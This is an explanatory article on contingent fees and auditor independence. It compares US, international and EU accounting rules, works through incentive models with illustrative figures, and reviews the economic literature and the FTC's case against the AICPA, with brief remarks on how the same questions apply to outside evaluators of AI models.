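# Contingent fees and auditor independence, from financial audits to AI evaluations

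## What is a contingent fee, and what does auditor independence mean?

A contingent fee is a payment whose existence or size depends on the result of the work. Lawyers who take a share of the damages and estate agents on commission are both paid this way. Their clients want an ally who will push for the result, but an auditor's job is to tell other people impartially whether something is as it should be. Accounting rules therefore ban contingent fees for audits. The question of whether to allow such fees now also arises for the outside organisations that test AI models for the companies that build them.

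An audit is an examination of a claim, an organisation or a system by someone who reports a conclusion that others rely on. Suppose a company wants a bank loan and shows the bank its accounts. The company is the auditee, and the bank is the user of the audit report. The auditor is an accounting firm that examines the accounts and gives an opinion on them. A "clean" opinion means that the firm found the accounts fairly stated. Usually the auditee pays the auditor and the user pays nothing, so the auditor's customer is the company it is examining.

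The auditor's signature adds to the company's own assurance only if the bank thinks the auditor would have refused to sign inaccurate accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made this argument when it rewrote its independence rules in 2000. In *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, it said that investors who doubt the auditor's independence will draw little confidence from the audit opinion and will be much less willing to buy the company's shares. The release also quotes a Supreme Court passage saying that even if the accounts are accurate, the audit could lose its value if investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate. The SEC repeated the point about investor confidence when it amended the rules again in 2020.

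### Fixed, hourly, staged and contingent fees

The US definition is in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, the rule on when the Commission will accept an auditor as independent. A fee is contingent if "no fee will be charged unless a specified finding or result is attained", or if its amount otherwise depends on the finding or result. The term therefore covers bonuses, percentages and sliding scales as well as all-or-nothing payments. It excludes fees set by a court or other public authority, and some fees in tax matters.

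Outside the United States, many accountants work under a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The professional body ACCA reproduces it for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). The code defines a contingent fee as one calculated on a predetermined basis that relates to the outcome of a transaction or the result of the service. Because the definition includes transactions, it covers fees that depend on events outside the audit, such as the sale of a company.

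Other ways of paying do not depend on the answer:

- With a fixed fee, the parties agree on one sum at the start.
- With an hourly fee, the auditor multiplies a rate by the hours worked.
- With a staged fee, the auditee pays instalments as the work reaches agreed points, say a third after planning, a third after testing and a third on delivery.

A fee is contingent if the amount an auditor earns for the same work depends on the auditor's conclusion or on a later event that the conclusion influences. A fee is not contingent just because it varies with the hours worked or is paid in stages.

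A payment can be a contingent fee whatever it is called. Accounting firms sometimes receive a "value added" payment on top of the agreed fee, when a client decides at the end that the work was worth more. In 2000 the SEC excluded these payments from its definition of a contingent fee, provided that no agreement, written or otherwise, committed the client to pay. Its chief accountant narrowed that exclusion in a letter, published as the SEC's *Office of the Chief Accountant* (2004). He wrote that any agreement to pay extra for results would impair independence, even one made by "a wink and a nod". A client that waits to decide on the payment until it knows whether the firm's advice succeeded is also paying a contingent fee. He had doubts about wholly voluntary payments too, because the firm wants a large payment and the client can withhold it if displeased.

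### Four things a fee can depend on

"Contingent" is a broad word, and the incentive it creates depends on what exactly triggers the money.

The simplest kind of contingent fee depends on the auditor's conclusion. The auditee pays for a clean opinion and pays less, or nothing, for an adverse one, so the auditor has a direct financial incentive to reach the favourable conclusion. A rival who paid only for a damning report would create an equally strong incentive in the other direction.

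A fee can instead depend on a later event that the conclusion helps to bring about, such as a loan, a stock market listing or the release of an AI model, even if the contract never mentions the opinion. The SEC gives the example of a $200,000 audit fee, half of it payable only if the client completes its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) within a year. The auditor then shares the client's interest in completing the offering. The more a clean opinion improves the odds of completion, the stronger the auditor's incentive to give one. Suppose the offering has a 90% chance of success after a clean opinion and a 10% chance after an adverse one. The $100,000 bonus is then worth $90,000 on average to an auditor who gives a clean opinion and $10,000 to one who gives an adverse opinion. The difference of $80,000 is 80% of the incentive that a $100,000 bonus for a clean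 opinion would create.

A contingent fee can instead depend on the number or size of the faults found. A company might pay a reviewer for each error in its records, or a share of the money the errors had cost it. This rewards searching, but it also rewards reporting faults that don't exist. A reviewer who finds no faults earns nothing, so the risk shifts from a false pass (a favourable conclusion about something deficient) towards a false alarm (an adverse conclusion about something sound).

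Last, the parties could hold back part of the fee until later events show whether the report was accurate. The auditor would collect it for passing a sound company or failing an unsound one. On a literal reading this is still a contingent fee, since the amount depends on how the work turns out, but it favours neither answer in advance. The practical difficulty is that someone has to determine later whether the report was accurate, and that person must also be independent.

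### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence in fact, which ACCA's text calls "independence of mind", is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches a conclusion without influence from interests that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance requires the auditor to avoid circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that someone's integrity or objectivity had been compromised.

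Auditors must be independent and also appear so because, as the SEC observes, people can rarely see objectivity directly, and investors' confidence therefore rests largely on perception. The SEC judges an auditor's state of mind mostly from outward facts, such as who owns what, who used to work for whom, and who pays the auditor and on what terms.

Independence in appearance depends on what an informed outsider would conclude, not on the auditor's public image. Under the international code, this outsider need not be an accountant but must have the knowledge to weigh all the facts that the auditor knew or should have known. The SEC's rule uses a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant circumstances. A secret payment therefore fails the test even if the public never hears of it, while an ill-informed rumour does not make an auditor fail. An auditor can still have one kind of independence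 without the other. An auditor who owns the client's shares but ignores them when judging the accounts is independent in fact but not in appearance. One who privately admires the founder, and lets a doubtful figure through for that reason, may look independent on every outward fact. The US rule requires both kinds of independence.

The code in ACCA's handbook sorts the circumstances that endanger independence into five threats:

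- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement or behaviour.
- Self-review: the auditor has to judge work that the auditor or a colleague did earlier, and does not judge it properly.
- Advocacy: the auditor promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work.
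- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively.

One circumstance can create several threats. An accountant assesses how serious each threat is, then removes it, reduces it to an acceptable level with safeguards such as an outside reviewer, or turns the job down.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe the professional codes as treating independence as a matter of people and money. They find this too narrow for AI agents, because an auditor's tools may run on the same underlying model as the system under audit and share its blind spots, and because the auditee's own software often produces the evidence. They also object that the codes give a yes-or-no verdict, and propose grades from 0 to 3. On the scale for who controls the auditor, 0 is self-review, 1 is a second team in the same reporting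 line, 2 is a separate organisation that the auditee pays, and 3 is an auditor whom someone other than the auditee appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. They place most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2. Their objection to verdicts seems a little overstated, given that accountants already assess threats by degree before reaching one. But the scale helps separate who pays the auditor from whether the fee depends on the result, since the same auditee could offer either a flat fee or a fee due only on a pass.

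### Why a contingent fee is a self-interest threat

Any fee from an auditee gives the auditor some interest in keeping the auditee content. Under the code that ACCA reproduces, a fee that the client negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat and may also create an intimidation threat. The code lists the extent to which the fee depends on the outcome of the service as one factor in how serious the threat is. A contingent fee therefore makes an existing conflict much more direct. An auditor on a flat fee who wants to please the client is thinking of future business, whereas a contingent fee makes payment for the current job depend on what the auditor concludes.

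This can matter even when the auditor is honest. The same code warns that bias, conscious or unconscious, affects professional judgement, and audits require many judgement calls, such as whether a customer will ever pay an old debt or how much a half-finished building is worth. Someone who stands to gain from one answer can lean towards it on many such calls without lying.

A success fee makes even an honest auditor's report less useful, because the reader can't tell that auditor from one who has been influenced by the fee. In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 loan applicants, 20 of them with seriously faulty accounts, and every auditor is competent enough to spot the faults. If the bank trusts all the auditors to report what they find, a clean opinion lowers the risk of faulty accounts from 20% to zero. If all the auditors work for success fees and the bank believes half of them would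 sign anything, it expects clean opinions for the 80 sound companies and 10 of the faulty ones. It then has to treat every clean opinion, including those from honest auditors, as carrying a 10 in 90 risk of faulty accounts, or about 11%. As a result, the bank can't give full credit to the honest auditor or to the sound company that paid for the audit.

### Five cases

A fee due only if the auditor gives a clean opinion is contingent on the auditor's own conclusion. An auditor who finds a serious fault is not paid.

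A fee paid on delivery of the report, whatever the report concludes, is conditional on completing the work but not contingent on the result. However, if the contract defines "delivery" as delivery of a report that the auditee accepts, and the auditee may reject one it dislikes, the fee does depend on the conclusion.

*Doing the Right Thing* (Pitkin, 2015), an article for New York accountants, gives two examples of a contingent fee, a percentage of a tax refund and a fee based on the size of a bank loan. The tax work is advice, not an audit, but the fee becomes a problem when the same firm also audits the client. The chief accountant's letter describes a firm that receives 30% of the tax its advice saves. As auditor, that firm would have to judge whether the accounts show the client's tax correctly, while its own income depended on the figure. The SEC added that a later challenge from the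 tax authority would not cure the problem, because the firm and its client would have even more of a common interest if both stood to lose money.

A bonus paid if a product ships by a certain date is a contingent fee if the product can't ship without a favourable report, or is much less likely to. Like the half-fee that depends on a stock market listing, it is contingent on a later event. A bonus for finishing the audit by a certain date may well encourage hasty work, but the auditor collects it whether the report is favourable or adverse.

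A fee that is higher because the work took longer is not contingent, because the auditor earns the extra money by doing extra work, not by reaching a particular answer. This is true even though the final sum is unknown at the start and may go along with the result, since messy books take longer to check and are more likely to contain serious faults. If two auditors each spend 400 hours at the same rate, they send the same bill even if one signs and the other refuses. Pitkin makes this point about fees quoted as a range, where the final fee depends on how the audit goes and how clean the records are, not on whether the opinion is clean. The US federal rule and the Ohio Administrative Code's *Contingent fees*, a state rule for accountants, both allow fees that vary with the complexity of the service. The fee would be contingent if the auditee agreed to pay for the extra hours only after a clean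 opinion.

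## How does a fee tied to the result change an audit?

A success fee gives the auditor a reason to prefer a favourable report, but how much it affects the report depends on what else the auditor stands to lose. The model below illustrates this trade-off with invented figures. It leaves out conscience and the unconscious bias that might change how the auditor reads the evidence.

### When an auditor will pass a doubtful system

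An auditor has examined a system and now puts probability p on its being deficient. Any flat fee arrives whatever the conclusion, so it doesn't affect the choice. What matters is the following:

- B is the bonus for a pass.
- dL is the expected cost to the auditor of a false pass. It is the chance d that someone catches the mistake, multiplied by the loss L that the auditor then suffers.
- C is the cost to the auditor of a false alarm, such as a dispute with a client whose system was sound all along.

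On average, passing the system is worth B − p × dL to the auditor, and failing it is worth −(1 − p) × C. Passing is the better choice when the first amount is larger. Collecting the terms in p gives a simple rule:

Pass if p is below (B + C) / (dL + C).

Suppose C is $100,000 and a false pass has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $4 million. Then dL is $400,000.

| Bonus for a pass | The auditor passes the system if the chance of a deficiency is below |
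|---|---|
| $0 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 40% |
| $200,000 | 60% |
| $300,000 | 80% |
| $400,000 | 100% |

Without a bonus, the auditor refuses to pass a system with more than a 20% chance of being deficient. A $300,000 bonus raises that threshold to 80%, so the auditor passes some systems that are probably deficient. Once the bonus B reaches dL, it covers the whole expected cost of a false pass, and the auditor has no financial reason to fail even a system it knows is deficient.

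The 20% threshold is right for users of the report only if a false pass hurts them four times as much as a false alarm, and the auditor's losses may not match theirs. But the bonus raises the threshold for a reason unrelated to the users' losses.

A related model, in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), deals with the size of an error instead of its probability. A manager reports a figure r, and the auditor would prefer the figure X. Accepting the report gives the auditor a payoff of −(r − X)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. Rejecting it gives a fixed payoff of −π². The auditor therefore accepts any figure within π of X. If X is 100, the auditor will accept anything up to 105 when π is 5, and anything up to 120 when π is 20. The paper measures independence by π. A larger π means less independence, because the auditor has more to lose by rejecting the report. A bonus that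 the auditor forfeits on rejection would have the same effect as a larger π. The manager in the model wants the highest figure the auditor will accept, so a larger π is likely to raise the figure in the accounts.

### Why an honest auditor may stop looking

So far, the auditor has done the work and only has to decide what to report. A bonus also affects how much work is worth doing. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a system has a hidden fault, and a $30,000 search would always find the fault if it exists. The auditor never lies and reports any fault it finds.

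Under a fixed fee, an auditor who skips the search passes the system, because 15% is below the 20% threshold. Passing it has an expected cost of $60,000 (15% of $400,000). Searching costs $30,000 and removes that expected cost, so the auditor gains a net $30,000 by searching.

With the $300,000 bonus, finding the fault still spares the auditor an expected cost of $400,000 but forfeits the bonus, so the discovery is worth only $100,000. A 15% chance of making it is worth $15,000, which is $15,000 less than the search costs. An auditor who doesn't search can still truthfully report that no fault came to light.

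In this example, the search is no longer profitable for the auditor once the bonus exceeds $200,000, half the amount that would make the auditor knowingly pass a deficient system. A success fee can therefore damage an audit even when it is much too small to work as a bribe. This damage is also harder to prove than a hidden test result, because an investigator would have to show that the auditor should have run a test it skipped.

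### What a reader can learn from a pass

Users of the report see that a system passed, but not why the auditor passed it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system that passed is still deficient. Suppose that 15% of systems are deficient, and that auditors on fixed fees pass 20% of the deficient systems and 95% of the sound ones. Under success fees, those pass rates rise to 70% and 99%. These rates are assumptions chosen to show the size of the effect.

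| For every 10,000 systems | Fixed fee | Success fee |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient systems that pass | 300 | 1,050 |
| Sound systems that pass | 8,075 | 8,415 |
| Chance that a system with a pass is deficient | 3.6% | 11.1% |
| Sound systems that fail | 425 | 85 |

Without an audit, a user would face a 15% risk that a system is deficient. A pass cuts that risk to 3.6% under a fixed fee, but only to 11.1% under a success fee. Under success fees, 340 fewer sound systems fail. An adverse report is also more believable when the auditor gave up money to issue it. Of the systems that fail, 84% are deficient under success fees, compared with 74% under fixed fees. But success fees also let through 750 more deficient systems, which most users want an audit to stop.

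Now suppose that half the auditors work under each kind of contract and users can't tell which is which. Of 20,000 systems, 17,840 pass and 1,350 of those are deficient, so users see a 7.6% chance that any system that passed is deficient. Like the bank that couldn't tell its honest auditors from the rest, they treat the fixed-fee auditors' passes as about twice as risky as they are. The success-fee auditors benefit because their passes look safer than they are.

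Success fees can make a pass less informative even when every auditor is honest and diligent. De and Sen (1997), in *Is Auditor Moral Hazard the Only Reason to Ban Contingent Fees*, studied a market in which managers know the true value of their firms and appoint auditors to signal it to investors. They concluded that good firms find it harder to distinguish themselves from bad ones if auditors earn more for favourable reports.

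A fee paid only on a pass could encourage weak companies to apply for audits, even if auditors are honest. Suppose a pass is worth $400,000 to any company, and honest auditors pass 95% of sound companies and 20% of weak ones. If the audit costs a flat $100,000, a weak company pays $100,000 for a 20% chance of gaining $400,000. It expects to lose $20,000, so it doesn't apply. Now suppose the auditor charges about $105,000, payable only on a pass. A sound company pays the same as before on average, but a weak company pays nothing if it fails. The weak company now expects to gain about $59,000, so it applies, and some of the weak companies that apply will pass.

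### When economic models favour pay that depends on results

It may still make sense for an auditor's pay to depend on their work. Economists have studied the question since the 1980s with agency models, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. A flat fee gives a self-interested agent no financial reason to do unseen work, so the principal will often want pay to depend on something it can see.

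Antle's *The Auditor as an Economic Agent* (1982) applied this reasoning to auditors. An owner hires an auditor to check on a manager whose interests conflict with the owner's, but the auditor has interests too. Antle's *Auditor Independence* (1984) treated independence as a problem of hidden conduct, since the manager and the auditor may both do better by colluding against the owner. *Optimal Contracts with a Utility-Maximizing Auditor* (Baiman, Evans and Noel, 1987) worked out the best contract between a principal and a self-interested auditor when the fee can be contingent. The principal in these models wants to know the truth and can design the auditor's pay to get it, unlike a company that offers its own auditor a bonus for a clean opinion.

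In other models, contingent fees distort what the auditor reports. In "Contingent Fees for Audit Firms" (1990), Dye, Balachandran and Magee argued that such fees may lead auditors to report estimates that differ from their own best estimates. An auditor can do this by changing a valuation slightly, without changing a fail to a pass.

In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Optimal Audit Contracts* (Melumad and Thoman, 1990), companies that want to borrow hire auditors to certify their financial reports, which may affect the interest rate they pay. In this model, a flat fee is rarely the best contract for a company. Depending on the parameters, the company may do better by paying more for a favourable report or more for an unfavourable one. Sometimes the fee serves to shift the cost of signalling from low-risk companies to high-risk ones, rather than to make the auditor work hard. A higher charge for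 an unfavourable report would plausibly shift the cost in this way.

Even so, the model gives a reason to ban contingent fees. Melumad and Thoman found that in some circumstances audits can be informative if the law requires flat fees, but not if companies are free to offer contingent contracts. So a contract that suits each company may leave lenders with worse information, and no single company can fix this by changing its own contract.

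*The Manager and the Auditor in a Double Moral Hazard Setting* (Feess and Nell, 1998) gives the most detailed argument for a contingent fee. In its model, investors lose money only if a manager makes a false statement and the auditor misses it. Neither person's effort is visible. If a court splits the loss between them, each bears only part of it and takes too little care. Feess and Nell propose a flat fee plus a payment from the manager to the auditor whenever the auditor detects a false statement.

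Suppose a missed false statement costs investors $1 million, and an auditor working at the efficient level, which minimises investors' losses plus the cost of everyone's effort, would miss 20% of false statements. The court makes the manager liable for 20% of the loss and the auditor for 80%, and the detection fee is $200,000. The auditor pays $800,000 for missing a false statement and receives $200,000 for catching one. The difference is $1 million, which is what the detection is worth to investors. The manager pays $200,000 for every false statement, as damages if the auditor misses it or as a fee if the auditor catches it. That equals the average harm from a false statement, so the manager also takes the right amount of care.

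The same result is possible if a court can't calculate the efficient split. The auditor is then liable for the whole $1 million but bears only the first $750,000 and insures the rest, while the detection fee rises to $250,000. The auditor is again $1 million better off catching the statement than missing it.

The result is mathematically sound, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that everyone is indifferent to risk and knows how effort affects detection. It also assumes that the auditor never mistakes a sound company for a bad one, so paying for detections can't produce false alarms. Liability is strict, meaning that the auditor pays for a missed false statement even after a careful audit, although Feess and Nell acknowledge that real auditors are liable only for negligence. The model also leaves out the possibility that an auditor who finds a false statement could take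 a bribe to keep quiet.

*Auditors' Incentives and Audit Quality* (Mahieux, 2022) models an auditor who can be tempted to hide a misstatement. It assumes that lawsuits and reputation don't give auditors enough reason to work hard. When an auditor finds a misstatement, the manager can offer a consultancy contract in return for a favourable report. This prospect can make the auditor search harder, because the auditor has nothing to trade until they find a misstatement, but it also makes the report less honest. Mahieux proposes banning consultancy for audit clients and allowing contingent fees for unfavourable opinions, so that auditors are rewarded for finding misstatements but not for hiding them. However, the model assumes that an auditor can't issue an unfavourable report without hard evidence, which rules out false alarms. Fees for unfavourable opinions therefore look better in the model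 than they might in practice.

Ye (2023) reviewed this literature in *The Theory of Auditing Economics* and noted research showing that contingent fees "do not necessarily result in untruthful reporting". That seems right for contingent fees in general, but it gives little support to the kind an auditee is most likely to offer, a fee paid for a favorable finding. In the models that make the best case for contingent pay, either the principal wants the truth or the auditor is rewarded for finding problems.

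### Could liability offset the bonus?

Even so, a ban might be unnecessary if auditors faced large enough penalties for false passes. They would then have good reason to resist the bonus, and companies could pay them however they liked. This is possible in principle in the threshold model, because a larger dL lowers the threshold.

With a $300,000 bonus, however, the expected liability must rise from $400,000 to $1.9 million to bring the threshold back to 20%, because each extra dollar of bonus needs five extra dollars of expected liability to cancel it. At a 10% chance of being caught, the auditor would need to face a loss of $19 million instead of $4 million. A smaller increase makes searching for the hidden fault worthwhile again, since the expected liability only has to exceed $500,000. But searches in real audits often leave some doubt, and the auditor would still resolve that doubt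 in the client's favour more often than under a fixed fee.

The auditor may also have less than $19 million to lose. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models the users of accounts as holding a claim on the auditor's wealth that they can exercise if the audit proves substandard. That claim can't be worth more than the auditor's wealth. If the auditor has $5 million to lose, the chance of being caught would have to rise from 10% to 38% to produce the same expected liability.

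In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder commits in advance to a level of verification, and the auditor sees it before deciding how hard to work. More verification leads to more effort. The stakeholder also chooses to verify more when the auditor has more at stake, because the threat of inspection then has a greater effect. This is a good argument for inspecting auditors under any kind of fee. It is a weaker argument for allowing success fees, since someone would have to pay for extra inspections whose only purpose was to cancel out a bonus.

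Heavier liability would also have to target auditors whose bonus depends on the result. If every auditor faced an expected liability of $1.9 million, those on fixed fees would fail any system with more than a 5% chance of being deficient, so many sound systems would fail. A court could avoid this by setting damages according to each auditor's contract, but it would need to know about the bonus, and a regulator who knows about the bonus can forbid it instead.

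Punishing the auditee instead can make collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) modelled shareholders who use an auditor's report to control a manager with private information, where the auditor and the manager may collude. Punishing the manager more harshly makes auditing more useful, but it also raises the bribe that the manager may offer. In the threshold model, dL and B would rise together if both parties faced heavier penalties. Kofman and Lawarrée found that the best arrangement may include random audits by outsiders who are more expensive but don't collude.

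*Maintaining Auditor Independence* is more optimistic about the courts. It returns to Antle's model and describes a simple mechanism that stops the manager and auditor from colluding, at almost no cost to the owner. The mechanism requires only that each avoids any choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the other does, and expects the other to do the same. The paper suggests that real institutions such as courts might play a similar role. That is a reasonable hope, but the model doesn't show that courts catch enough false passes, or impose large enough losses, to outweigh a particular bonus. Ye reports that in the existing theory, higher liability increases audit effort only under some conditions.

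### Could reputation or disclosure do it?

Reputation enters the model in the same way as liability. An auditor who gives false passes may lose future clients, and that loss forms part of L. Reputation has the same weakness too, since a false pass that nobody discovers does not harm it. The person who decides whether to pass a system may also bear too little of the loss. Suppose the partner in charge of an audit receives 20% of a $300,000 bonus but bears only 5% of the firm's $400,000 expected loss. The partner gains $60,000 and risks $20,000, and so profits from passing any system, even though the firm would lose by passing one it knew to be deficient. A reputation for strictness can also lose an auditor business when auditees choose their auditors, since future fees can act as a hidden bonus. Ye lists the effects of reputation among the subjects theorists still need to analyse.

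Disclosure informs the reader but doesn't change the auditor's incentives. If every report stated how the company paid the auditor, users could tell a pass with a 3.6% risk from one with an 11.1% risk. Honest auditors on fixed fees would no longer be judged by the 7.6% average. But an auditor on a success fee would still skip the search and pass 70% of deficient systems.

Disclosure could improve the audits themselves only by changing which contracts companies choose. If contracts are secret, a lender who will accept a risk of up to 10% accepts every pass, at a risk of 7.6%. If contracts are public, the same lender turns away companies that paid a success fee, which gives those companies a strong reason to switch to a fixed fee. A lender who would accept 12% takes either kind of pass, so disclosure changes nothing. Disclosure therefore works only if users read it, understand what it implies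 and are willing to refuse a company because of it. People who rely on a pass without seeing the report, such as a company's customers, can't do this.

According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring companies in 1978 to disclose the other services they bought from their auditors. It repealed the requirement in 1982 because it had concluded that the information was not useful enough to investors in general to justify the rule. Few companies then volunteered the information. Investors might well react more strongly to a bonus for a clean opinion, which is a more obvious threat to an auditor's independence than consultancy fees are. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that publishing an auditor's financial ties will by itself make companies give them up.

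## What do accounting rules forbid, and why?

All the main accounting rules forbid an auditor to charge an audit fee that depends on the result. Regulators and professional bodies ban such fees instead of relying on lawsuits, reputation or disclosure to offset them. The rules differ on contingent fees for other work that the audit firm does for the same client, such as tax advice, and on which fees count as contingent when a court or government agency has a say in the amount.

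### Five rules compared

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for certified public accountants (CPAs) in the United States, covers contingent fees in section 1.510 of its code of conduct. Auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC must also meet the Commission's Rule 2-01, which covers contingent fees in paragraph (c)(5). Rule 2-01 also restricts auditors' employment and business ties with their clients, and some of the other services they can sell them, according to the opening note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021). The same auditors answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The PCAOB bans contingent fees in Rule 3521 of its *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*.

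Outside the United States, the main texts are the IESBA's international code and Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014). Article 4 bans contingent fees for statutory (legally required) audits of "public-interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers. An older EU directive already required member states to ban them for all statutory audits, so auditors of smaller companies can't charge them either.

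| Rule | What makes a fee contingent | What the rule bars | Exceptions | Can safeguards make a barred fee acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICPA section 1.510 | No fee is due without a specified finding or result, or the amount depends on one | Any contingent fee from a client whose accounts the firm audits or reviews, and from some other clients; contingent fees for preparing anyone's tax return or refund claim | Fees that courts or public authorities fix; tax fees that depend on court results or agency findings | No |
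| IESBA code | The parties agree beforehand on a way of calculating the fee that depends on how a transaction turns out or on the service's result | A contingent fee for an audit or other assurance engagement; some contingent fees for other services to the same client | Fees that a court or other public authority sets | No, but they can reduce the threat from fees that the code doesn't bar |
| SEC Rule 2-01(c)(5) | As in the AICPA rule, with product sales added | Any contingent fee or commission from an audit client | As in the AICPA rule, but the SEC's staff read the tax exception much more narrowly | No |
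| PCAOB Rule 3521 | As in the SEC rule | Any contingent fee or commission from an audit client, direct or indirect, including for work by the firm's affiliates | Amounts that courts or public authorities fix and that don't depend on a finding or result | No |
| EU Article 4 | As in the IESBA code, for audit fees only | A contingent fee for the statutory audit of a public-interest entity | Fees that a court or competent authority sets | No |

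Under the three American definitions, a fee is contingent if its amount depends on a finding or result. Under the international and European definitions, the fee must also have been calculated on a "predetermined basis". Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the European wording for Irish auditors. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept almost the same definition in its amended version of *Title II Conditions for carrying out statutory audit of public interest entities*.

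Read literally, these words do not cover a client that decides, after a clean opinion, to send its auditor an extra $50,000, because the payment was not made on a predetermined basis. The SEC's exclusion for wholly voluntary "value added" payments leaves a similar gap. But an auditor who has received one such payment may well expect another next year, even if nobody mentions it.

None of the five rules lets an auditor keep a contingent fee for the audit and offset it with a safeguard such as outside review. A reviewer might catch a doubtful judgement, but could not easily catch a test that the auditor never ran. Under the SEC and PCAOB rules, a firm that takes such a fee is not independent, whatever its state of mind. The client may then have to pay another firm to repeat the audit, because the law requires an independent one.

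The international code has a procedure for firms that discover a breach. The firm must end the arrangement, assess how far it affected the audit, and discuss it with the people who oversee the client's management. If no action can deal with the consequences satisfactorily, the firm must resign. This procedure limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't allow a firm to agree to a contingent audit fee, even with added protections.

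### Other fees from an audit client

Audit firms often sell tax work and other advice to the companies they audit. Article 4 of the EU regulation bars contingent fees only for the audit itself, though Article 5 bans auditors from selling many other services to public-interest entities, whatever the fee. The American rules bar auditors from charging audit clients a contingent fee for any service.

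The SEC explained the ban on contingent fees in 2000 with the example of an auditor who helps a client claim more tax credits. The client might pay a percentage of the credits, a base fee plus a percentage of credits above a set amount, or a base fee plus an agreed "value added" sum. Under each arrangement, the audit firm gains more if the credits are as large as possible, a point the SEC's chief accountant stressed when he quoted the passage in 2004. The firm then has a stake in a figure it must audit, even though its audit fee is fixed.

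This is a good reason to ban contingent fees that depend on figures in the accounts, but the American rules go further. Suppose an audit firm reviews a large client's phone bills, saves it $200,000 and keeps 10%. No important judgement in the audit depends on the phone bills, yet the $20,000 fee breaches the SEC's rule. The best defence of such a broad ban is that, if harmless contingent fees were legal, the firm that wanted the fee would be the first to decide whether it was harmless.

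The international code does rely on that kind of judgement. It bars a contingent fee for other services to an audit client in three situations:

- The firm that signs the audit opinion charges the fee, and the fee is material to that firm.
- Another firm in the same network charges it, takes a significant part in the audit, and finds the fee material to its own income.
- The result of the service, and so the fee, depends on a judgement in the audit about a material amount in the accounts.

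"Material" means large enough to matter. When the rules don't forbid a contingent fee, the firm still has to weigh the threat to its independence. It considers how widely the fee could vary, whether an outside authority decides the outcome, and how the transaction affects the accounts. It can reduce the threat by agreeing on the basis of payment in writing beforehand, or by having the work reviewed by someone who took no part in the service.

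The size of a fee relative to the firm's income is a weak test for a large firm. If a firm with $2 billion in revenue stands to earn $500,000 for finding a client $5 million in tax credits, the fee is 0.025% of its revenue. The firm could reasonably call that immaterial, but it might still matter a great deal to the partner who brings it in. The test about audit judgements works better here. If the client's profit is $40 million, the credits are clearly material and the auditor has to judge whether they will stand, so the code would bar the fee. The code would probably allow the phone-bill fee.

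The AICPA's ban covers clients for whom the accountant performs an audit, a review (a lighter check), or an examination of financial forecasts. It also covers clients for whom the accountant compiles financial statements, which means arranging the client's figures without giving any assurance that they are right, if outsiders are likely to use the statements and the compilation report doesn't disclose that the accountant lacks independence. Disclosure can be enough for a compilation because the reader isn't relying on the accountant's assurance. It wouldn't work for an audit, because there is no reason to have one if the auditor isn't independent.

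The AICPA's ban applies both during the audit and throughout the period that the accounts cover. A firm that earned a success fee from a company in March can't audit that calendar year's accounts, even if the company appoints it in December, long after paying the fee. Otherwise, a firm could collect a success fee and then become the auditor.

States have put similar bans into their own rules, which bind accountants whether or not they belong to the AICPA. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 1430.3020 Contingent Fees*, for example, bars a registered public accountant from taking a contingent fee for any professional service to an audit or review client. Such rules depend on who counts as the client. *Commissions and Contingent Fees*, from New Jersey's society of CPAs (NJCPA), reports the AICPA ethics division's view that a business client is the business itself, not its owners. If the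 state board agreed, an accountant could audit a family company and charge its owner a contingent fee for separate work. That looks like a weakness, because the owner often has the most to gain from flattering accounts. The PCAOB narrows this gap for the companies under its authority by counting a client's affiliates as part of the client and covering indirect payments.

### How competition law narrowed the ban

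The AICPA used to forbid its members to take contingent fees from any client, including those they didn't audit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, treated this wider ban as an agreement among competitors to limit how they could charge. About three-quarters of the country's CPAs belonged to the AICPA, so its ethics code governed how most of the profession could compete.

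The AICPA gave in before the case reached a hearing. The FTC had sent it a letter of complaint in 1987, and Texas accountant H. D. Vest had threatened to sue. According to the Associated Press' *CPA Group Votes to End Ban on Fees for Financial Planning*, the AICPA's ruling council voted 191 to 5 in August 1988 to drop bans it had maintained for 82 years. CPAs had long defended the bans as a protection against conflicts of interest.

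The FTC issued its formal complaint in July 1990, along with a settlement in which the AICPA did not admit breaking the law. As an example of work the ban could deter, the complaint described a CPA offering to pursue a state government's claim for a federal refund under Medicare, the health programme for older people, and to charge only if the refund came through. The FTC charged that by preventing such offers and various kinds of advertising, the AICPA had restrained competition in price and quality and harmed consumers.

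The consent order required the AICPA to stop restricting contingent fees, with two exceptions. The AICPA could still ban them for clients who also received "attest services", the order's term for audits, reviews, examinations of forecasts and some compilations. It could also ban them for preparing tax returns and refund claims for any client. Section 1.510 still follows this division closely. Two commissioners, Azcuenaga and Owen, dissented.

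The FTC's complaint challenged the ban only for clients for whom the CPA was not also doing attest work. In comments to state regulators, FTC staff went further and argued that accountants should be able to take contingent fees from attest clients for non-attest work, though not for the audit itself. That would have allowed the phone-bill fee, and also a fee based on a share of tax credits, which the SEC later gave as an example of what compromises an auditor.

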